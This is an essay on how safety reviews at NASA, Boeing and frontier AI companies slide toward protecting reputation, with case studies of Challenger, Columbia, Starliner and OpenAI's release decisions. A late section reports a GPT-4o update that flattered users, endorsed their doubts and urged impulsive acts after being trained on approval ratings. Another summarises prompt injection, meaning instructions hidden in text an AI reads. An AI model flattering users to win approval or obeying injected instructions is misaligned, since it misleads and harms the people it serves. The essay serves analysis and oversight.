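# Why safety reviews come to protect an organisation's reputation, and what keeps them honest

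## What a safety review is, and the three pressures on it

A safety review is an organised judgement, made before or after a decision, of how dangerous a product or activity is and whether it may go ahead. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and space agencies have run such reviews for decades. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, now run them too. Before OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) releases a major new model, some of its employees test the model for dangerous abilities, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and advise the executives on release. The company pays these reviewers, even though they may delay its launch. In older industries, reviewers in the same position have sometimes given honest warnings and sometimes produced paperwork that protected the organisation without reducing the danger.

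### From the first test to the release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

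Staff first decide which scores would be worrying, then run automated tests. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would find ways round the refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group may decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.

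The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees the executives and may reverse a decision.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Safety review is also moving earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. It proposed the safety case (a structured argument, backed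 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) as the eventual standard.

Anthropic's approval chain ends similarly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists draft the assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models impose similar risks anyway.

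Outsiders may struggle to learn even this much about other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. Most policies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so actual practice may be better or worse.

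The public sees this work through three documents. One is a safety framework, such as the policies just described, in which a company promises in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

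A system card accompanies a particular model's release and describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers, whether the model deceives users, and how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour. It includes tests by two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

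Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some internal ones, and sets out Anthropic's argument about how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them.

### Finding danger and managing blame

Any of these documents can serve two purposes. One is substantive risk assessment, in which reviewers try to find out how likely harm to people is and how bad it would be. The other is reputational protection, in which they try to limit the organisation's blame, embarrassment or legal exposure, whatever the real risk.

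The best-known account of how organisations slide from one to the other is *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Power separated primary risks, the dangers that experts are trained to deal with, from secondary risks, the damage to the experts and their employer if something goes wrong and people ask who was responsible. Accountability is the usual cure for carelessness, but Power argued that as the public, regulators and courts demand more of it, experts pay more attention to secondary risks. They keep records that will look defensible later, hedge their opinions with disclaimers, and avoid judgements that could later look wrong. The organisation ends up with more risk management but less of the frank expert opinion that risk management needs.

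Assessing danger and protecting the company often coincide, since a company that prevents a disaster also prevents the scandal. One way to tell which purpose reviewers are serving is whether they revise a finding because of new evidence about harm or because they learn who will read it. Outsiders may not be able to tell. If a company deletes a passage on how a model helped testers plan an attack, readers see the same gap whether the company feared helping real attackers or getting a bad headline. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction. The list doesn't include embarrassment, but it is expressly open-ended, and the company expects many of its stated reasons to be very general.

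### Legal, reputational and hierarchical pressure

Legal pressure arises because a company's written words can be used as evidence that it knew of a danger or broke a promise. California's law on frontier AI, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. They also found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to important steps such as pausing development. The companies chose those phrases before the law took effect in January 2026, so the fines cannot explain them, but the fines do give company lawyers a reason to keep them. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance document based on specific Californian and European obligations, and keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its own framework.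 Lawyers can also try to keep a finding out of court by bringing the research under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice.

Reputational pressure comes from the review's other readers, who include customers, journalists, investors and possible recruits. AI companies tend to publish their safety findings on the day they launch the product, so the same text has to both warn and sell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens by presenting "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and its second sentence discloses that the model is the company's first to reach the Critical level for cyberattack. The disclosure is prominent and serious, but whoever drafts such a page knows that it is also meant to sell the product.

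Hierarchical pressure works through reviewers' jobs, because they report to people who can promote them, overrule them or reorganise their team. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, reviewers can see that executives have the power to make such decisions.

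These pressures can affect a review even if nobody lies. A reviewer might choose the milder of two accurate words, or a manager might schedule a test for after the launch. Over time, a group can come to accept as normal what was once a danger sign under its own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance.

### What a written warning costs: an example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the pressure. Suppose a review costs nothing, and a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to the public, of which the company would have to pay $200 million. A $5 million fix would halve that chance. If the company ships the model unchanged after a reviewer has warned of the danger in writing, it would have to pay $400 million for the same harm, because courts treat a known danger more harshly than an unknown one.

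| What the company does | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | 2% × $200m = $4m | 2% × $1,000m = $20m |
| Looks and fixes | $5m + 1% × $200m = $7m | $5m + 1% × $1,000m = $15m |
| Looks and ships anyway | 2% × $400m = $8m | 2% × $1,000m = $20m |

Fixing the problem is best for society. Once the warning exists, it is also best for the company, because fixing costs it $7 million and ignoring the warning costs $8 million. But the company's costs are lowest, at $4 million, if nobody looks for the problem. A manager who suspects a problem of roughly this size therefore saves the company $3 million by making sure no one writes the finding, at an expected cost to society of $5 million. The manager can do this by leaving one test off the plan, without suppressing a report or overruling a reviewer.

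The extra penalty for ignored warnings makes people reluctant to write warnings, but it also gives the company a reason to act on them. If the penalty were abolished, reviewers could write freely, but the company would still ship without the fix. Looking and then shipping would cost it $4 million, the same as not looking, while the fix would cost $7 million.

Doubling the company's liability for failing to look makes looking and fixing the cheapest choice. It still costs $7 million, while not looking now costs 2% of $400 million, or $8 million. Any liability above 1.75 times the original $200 million would be enough. If lawmakers instead raised liability whether or not the company had looked, its bill for an accident would have to exceed $500 million before the fix paid for itself. A rule aimed at wilful ignorance gets the same result with a smaller increase in liability. Its weakness is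 proof, since a court must decide what counts as having looked, and a company could run a feeble test, find nothing, and cite the result.

### The case for trusting the company

Many economists would object that the example leaves out the company's strongest reason to be careful, its wish to stay in business. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they pay, and no court will enforce a promise of quality. A seller can therefore save money by cheating, but only once, because buyers find out and leave. Honest sellers charge somewhat more than their costs, and a seller who cheats loses that margin in every later year. If the margin is worth *m* a year and the interest rate is *r*, the future stream is worth *m*/*r*, and the seller stays honest as long as *m*/*r*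 exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Money already sunk in a brand strengthens the effect, since the brand is worth little once customers have gone.

If the company in the example earns an extra $30 million a year because customers trust it, that future profit is worth $300 million at an interest rate of 10%. An accident that destroyed this trust would cost the company $500 million in total, up from $200 million. That is exactly the level at which looking and fixing costs no more than not looking. If the company had more than $300 million of future profit to lose, it would look and fix unprompted. Frontier AI companies have revenues in the billions, so their stake could easily be larger.

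There is evidence on this side too. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Companies also sometimes volunteer bad news. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This is evidence that the company does not hide every alarming result. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of result, because a model rated dangerously good at hacking also looks very capable to buyers, while a finding that the safeguards fail has no such appeal.

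Klein and Leffler's mechanism also depends on buyers who suffer from poor quality, learn of it and go elsewhere. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model the attacker used, and investigators may never find out which model it was. Buyers also learn slowly when harm is rare, because a company whose carelessness creates a 2% chance of harm will usually cause none. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe could exceed that amount.

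The public may also punish a company for the finding, as well as for the accident. Suppose the company has $800 million of future profit at stake, so that an accident would cost it the full $1 billion. Its interests now match society's, and it prefers the fix, at $15 million, to not looking, at $20 million. But if news of the finding alone would drive away more than $5 million of business, the company again prefers not to look. Whether concern for reputation makes a company careful or quiet therefore depends a good deal on whether outsiders are more likely to hear about accidents or findings and hold them against it.

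The other argument for leaving review with the company is that its staff have worked with the model for months, and an outsider could not make some of the judgements from a table of scores. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its thresholds, for the automation of AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Insiders can also be frank about their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late and running evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but the company that assessed the lapses also employed the people who reported them.

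In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of the argument from knowledge. They write that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. But without those details, they argue, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding, and companies that do let evaluators in can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the argument, and propose giving independent auditors deep access under strict secrecy. OpenAI began a version of this in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from inside, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

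## NASA: how a known defect came to count as acceptable

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance by studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, past rubber seals called O-rings that had stiffened in the cold. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known of trouble in these joints since 1977 and had discussed it repeatedly in formal reviews. The main record of those reviews is the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* by the Rogers Commission, which the former secretary of state William Rogers chaired.

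### How the seals passed review

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. The joints that workers closed at the launch site, called field joints, had two O-rings each, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the joint shut, and they did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. In a pressure test in 1977, the joint bent open instead. Thiokol doubted that this mattered, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In 1978 and 1979 he wrote memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

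After more tests, Marshall's managers conceded in 1982 that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required a backup for such parts, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. But managers still regarded the backup as sound in all but the worst cases, and most problem reports kept the old, less serious category until after the accident.

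The boosters parachuted into the sea after each launch, so inspectors could take the joints apart and look at the rings.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Left it out of the next flight's top-level review and out of Marshall's problem-tracking system |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches and recorded that erosion was no bar to future launches |
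| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Hot gas had passed the main ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a backup ring | Accepted Thiokol's conclusion that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In the joint at a booster's nozzle, the main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
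| October 1985 | Gas had passed the main ring in two field joints | Did not mention it at the next flight's top-level review |

Until 1984, any erosion of a ring was a sign that the joint was not working as designed. That year, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held pressure. Erosion up to the calculated limit now counted as allowable, with a margin of about 5%, and a flight that stayed within that limit raised no alarm.

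On the April 1985 flight, damage to one main ring far exceeded the allowance. The model had assumed that the main ring would seal, but this one never did. NASA blamed a weak leak test before launch, raised the test pressure for that joint, and kept the model for the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later told Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the other. Engineers at both organisations knew that the higher test pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and that gas reached the rings through those holes.

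A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy had imposed this one himself, and he waived it six times in a row before Challenger. He told the Commission that it required him to check whether new damage lay within past experience. That is a much weaker test, because every damaged flight that landed safely widened the range of past experience. The officials above Marshall did not know that the constraint existed. They had also missed the warning that cold was a factor, which appeared in an 18-page briefing in February 1985 but not in the one-page version for headquarters nine days later. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers had not finished a fix. Brian Russell, who had written the internal request, told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

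### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). They asked for a telephone conference, which was held that evening. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned the company six months earlier that a field joint failure could kill a crew, explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly and described the soot that inspectors had found behind the rings after the 53°F flight. Someone replied that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Others on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F.

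Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. No written launch criterion covered joint temperature, and he objected to inventing one on the eve of a launch, when a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes.

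During the break Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued the case again with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives then decided among themselves. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching. When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

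Lund explained to the Rogers Commission that the two sides had swapped roles. At every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said of that night, and he had noticed the change only days later. Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of the launch, and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, never heard about the argument. No one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety with a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the relevant shuttle work, and another spent a tenth.

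### What the flight records could have shown

A chart that played a large part in the discussion that night showed seven flights with damaged field joints and left out every flight without damage. The seven flights' temperatures ran from 53°F to 75°F with no clear trend, and people on the call concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. In a 1989 reanalysis, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley identify the omission as the mistake and explain that people felt the undamaged flights contributed no information.

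They contributed most of it. The Commission counted damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, since the dividing line comes from the data. The Commission's flight table also shows that all four cold flights came after the increase in leak-test pressure on the field joints, so pressure might explain some of the apparent effect of cold. But among the fifteen flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damaged field joints, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. Thiokol also had bench tests that pointed the same way. The rubber kept contact with a moving metal plate at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes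 at 50°F.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of damage to a ring change linearly with temperature. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at the launch temperature of 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The first figure is rough because it extends the line 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. It still shows how much depended on the burden of proof. With a 13% risk, nobody could have shown that the launch was safe, but engineers could not have proved that it would fail either, since it would probably have succeeded.

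In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA's record of 24 safe flights before Challenger could not support that figure, because a run that long would happen 79% of the time even if the true risk were 1 in 100. Feynman also objected to the managers' use of the term "safety factor". Erosion had gone only a third as deep as the damage a ring could survive, and they called this a "safety factor of three". If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers had not meant the beam to crack.

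Feynman found the same relaxing of standards in the main engines, which no one had blamed for the accident. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA's reviewers came to count only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. He saw no sign of gradually relaxed standards in the shuttle's software. A separate group tested every change as a hostile customer would, and treated each error it found as a serious event. However, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

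Feynman could not tell whether managers quoted 1 in 100,000 to keep their funding or because they believed it. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center suggests, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, that the lack of a better number dates back to the Apollo programme. Estimates of the danger were then so alarming, he writes, that managers stopped the analysis to avoid frightening the public, and the shuttle's designers later accepted risks that nobody had measured. If he is right, concern for reputation was a cause of the later ignorance. Blaming the whole accident on the missing analysis goes too far, though, because the engineers who opposed the launch had enough evidence without it.

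### Vaughan's explanation and the case for a knowing gamble

Vaughan published her study, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, ten years after the accident, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* still relies on its conclusions in its account of the teleconference. She had expected to find misconduct and looked for broken rules, but many of the apparent violations, such as the waivers, were procedures that NASA's rules provided for.

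Vaughan described a cycle that repeated from flight to flight. Engineers saw a sign of danger and officially recorded it as a problem. They studied it, found a technical reason to think it tolerable, and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back, and the group judged the next sign against the new, wider standard. Vaughan thought two things kept the cycle going. Schedules and tight budgets had become so ordinary that people treated them as part of good engineering, and people at each level of the organisation saw only a summary of what those below them knew. On her account, the disaster happened without anyone having to decide to take a reckless risk, because people were doing their jobs as their colleagues expected.

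The rival view is that managers knew the seal was dangerous and flew anyway to keep the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. The words in brackets matter because a manager who only should have known may have sincerely persuaded himself that there was no danger, rather than knowingly risking lives. There is plenty of evidence of pressure. Two NASA officials told investigators that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied this. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that Thiokol might lose the booster contract. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

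Managers' treatment of dangers in the written launch criteria is better evidence of what they believed about the seal than the pressure they were under. On 27 January they had called off a launch because of crosswinds, even though this put the schedule back. Late that night, after the teleconference, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, and that NASA could lose some parachutes. The launch criteria covered recovery weather but not joint temperature, and he did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He told the Commission that he still regarded that argument as a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. A man hiding a gamble might have said the same, but the pattern fits someone who judged danger by the list. Boisjoly's own comfort with earlier flights in warmer weather also supports Vaughan's case.

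Her claim that people followed the rules is too strong. The Rogers Commission pointed out that NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to the programme manager, and that Marshall had not done so. The requirements were scattered across many documents, and a 1983 revision had dropped much of the duty to report safety problems upwards, so Marshall may have broken the rule out of confusion. The silence on the last night is harder to excuse, because Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had advised his boss to warn Aldrich and his boss decided against it.

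Vaughan's account therefore explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the idea of a knowing gamble does. It explains the final half-hour less well, because Thiokol's managers had little new evidence to discuss beyond a test in which a ring with a deeper cut had still sealed, and their customer had just made clear that it was unhappy.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint with a third O-ring and heaters, created a new safety office at headquarters, and resumed flights in 1988. Fifteen years later it lost a second shuttle after again coming to accept a known defect. During the launch of Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

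The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. Foam nevertheless hit it on most flights, and because the orbiters kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as maintenance to be done before the next mission. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers declined to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

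Engineers who saw film of foam hitting Columbia's wing during launch wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. They or their colleagues made three requests, and managers turned down or cancelled all of them, partly because no one could show that the pictures were mandatory. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to assess the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, on whose report Vaughan worked, recognised the same reversed burden of proof as in 1986. When the board fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, the foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The board judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early.

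The board also found that the safety organisation lacked the authority and resources to act as an independent check. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and attended the key meetings without objecting. The board recommended a technical authority outside the programme, with its own funding and sole power to grant waivers, and cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a model. NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre in 2003, removed the foam ramp that had caused the damage, and began to inspect each shuttle in orbit.

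NASA's leaders could still overrule a safety objection. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both said the next shuttle was not ready to launch because foam might break off again. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men put their dissent in writing, and NASA discussed it publicly. In 1986, by contrast, the people with authority over the Challenger launch had not known that anyone had objected.

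### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing had built for NASA. Several thrusters failed on the approach, which made the spacecraft hard to steer. It docked, but after months of debate NASA and Boeing sent it home empty. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months after their launch. NASA published a 311-page investigation in February 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

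The Starliner investigators found "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Jared Isaacman, the current administrator, called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure. Starliner had already had problems on uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, and The Space Review reports Isaacman as saying that the inquiries into those flights had not done enough about the root cause. This resembles the O-ring history, in which NASA also investigated, found an explanation, and flew again before it understood the fault. In remarks quoted in Exterra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, Isaacman held NASA responsible as well as Boeing, because NASA had accepted the capsule Boeing built and launched the crew.

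NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, which KQ2 explains as an incident with more than $2 million of damage, loss of control or destruction of a vehicle, or a death. The steering trouble had been plain since the day of docking, twenty months earlier. Classification had mattered in the shuttle programme too. Marshall had not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly with Aldrich's office, so the formal process never required anyone there to deal with it.

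Isaacman's frankness is welcome, but he was judging his predecessors' decisions, which is easier for an administrator than criticising his own. Boeing said the report would reinforce work already under way (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

### Rehberger on AI products

Simon Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI products. Rehberger's main example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI system will read. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore such instructions, but companies increasingly let models act on untrusted text with less human checking, because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wonders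 whether anyone will care until an attack does serious and well-publicised economic damage.

The reasoning that Rehberger criticises is even weaker for AI products than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until a product has access to something worth stealing, whereas the weather at a launch was a matter of chance. NASA also had a clearer standard to drift from. Its written design allowed no erosion, and inspectors measured erosion after each flight, so the Commission could later trace every step away from the rule. Many AI products have no written limit on how often a model may obey a stranger's instructions, so a company can relax its practice a little with each release without anyone having to sign a waiver. Some companies get explicit warnings, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident of 2026, which makes it easier to establish who knew of a danger and accepted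 it.

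## OpenAI's release decisions, 2024 to 2026

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could speak and listen as well as write. It was the company's first major model since December 2023, when it published its Preparedness Framework and promised to test for catastrophic risks before release. That July, people inside the company told The Washington Post that executives had fixed the launch date and that the safety team had squeezed the tests into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the testing started. Employees mostly expected the model to pass, but one complained that the company had planned the celebration before it knew whether the launch was safe.

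A member of the team responsible for the tests thought they were sufficient, but not the best way to do the job. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The complaint and the reply can both be true, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up a strange result. GPT-4o passed, and no one has since shown that the tests missed a catastrophic ability. But that is weak evidence that the next model can safely be tested as quickly, just as the shuttle's successful landings were weak evidence that its O-rings were safe.

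In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to give automated tests a larger role, citing the faster pace of its releases. Covering the revision, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

### The update that flattered its users

Ten days after that revision, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company later acknowledged that the model had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it published a detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

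OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked helpful on its own. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in automated tests before release, and the small number of live users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's launch tests did not measure it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than an impression nobody could quantify and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Roger Boisjoly had likewise been unable to quantify his concerns before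 the Challenger launch.

The A/B test was a less independent check than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval and the test measured that same approval. A flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The expert testers weren't judging whether they enjoyed the answers, but OpenAI gave their reports less weight because they were subjective.

The Preparedness Framework did not provide another check for the problem, because it covers only catastrophic harm and applies to a minor update only if the model's abilities rise unexpectedly. The 15 April revision had also removed persuasion, the category closest to flattery, from the list of abilities OpenAI tracks.

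After the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to start treating bad behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. The promise applies even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. OpenAI did not give the testers a veto, so managers still decide which impressions are serious enough to block a launch.

### Advice, decisions and the rival clause

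Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the executives they advise decide whether to reappoint them. The chief executive may reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for most launches, but a member who wants a long delay has to argue against these instructions as well as the schedule.

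Other provisions give dissent some protection. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Any employee can report a suspected breach. A board committee oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. The committee was announced in May 2024, the month GPT-4o launched.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on a second dangerous model prevent little harm once attackers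 can use the first.

But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer.

In its ordinary work, the group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This step carries no separate duty to announce anything, so a reader of the final decision might not be able to tell how much a rival's conduct influenced it. OpenAI did not cite the rival clause in its main public statements about releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model that tested the rest of the framework in 2026.

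### How OpenAI came to release GPT-6 Astra

If a model reached the Critical level in cyberattack, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, it still described the update as future work.

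| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
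| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Expanded the system card's account of what its alignment tests could not show |
| 28 September | Was reported to be withholding the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

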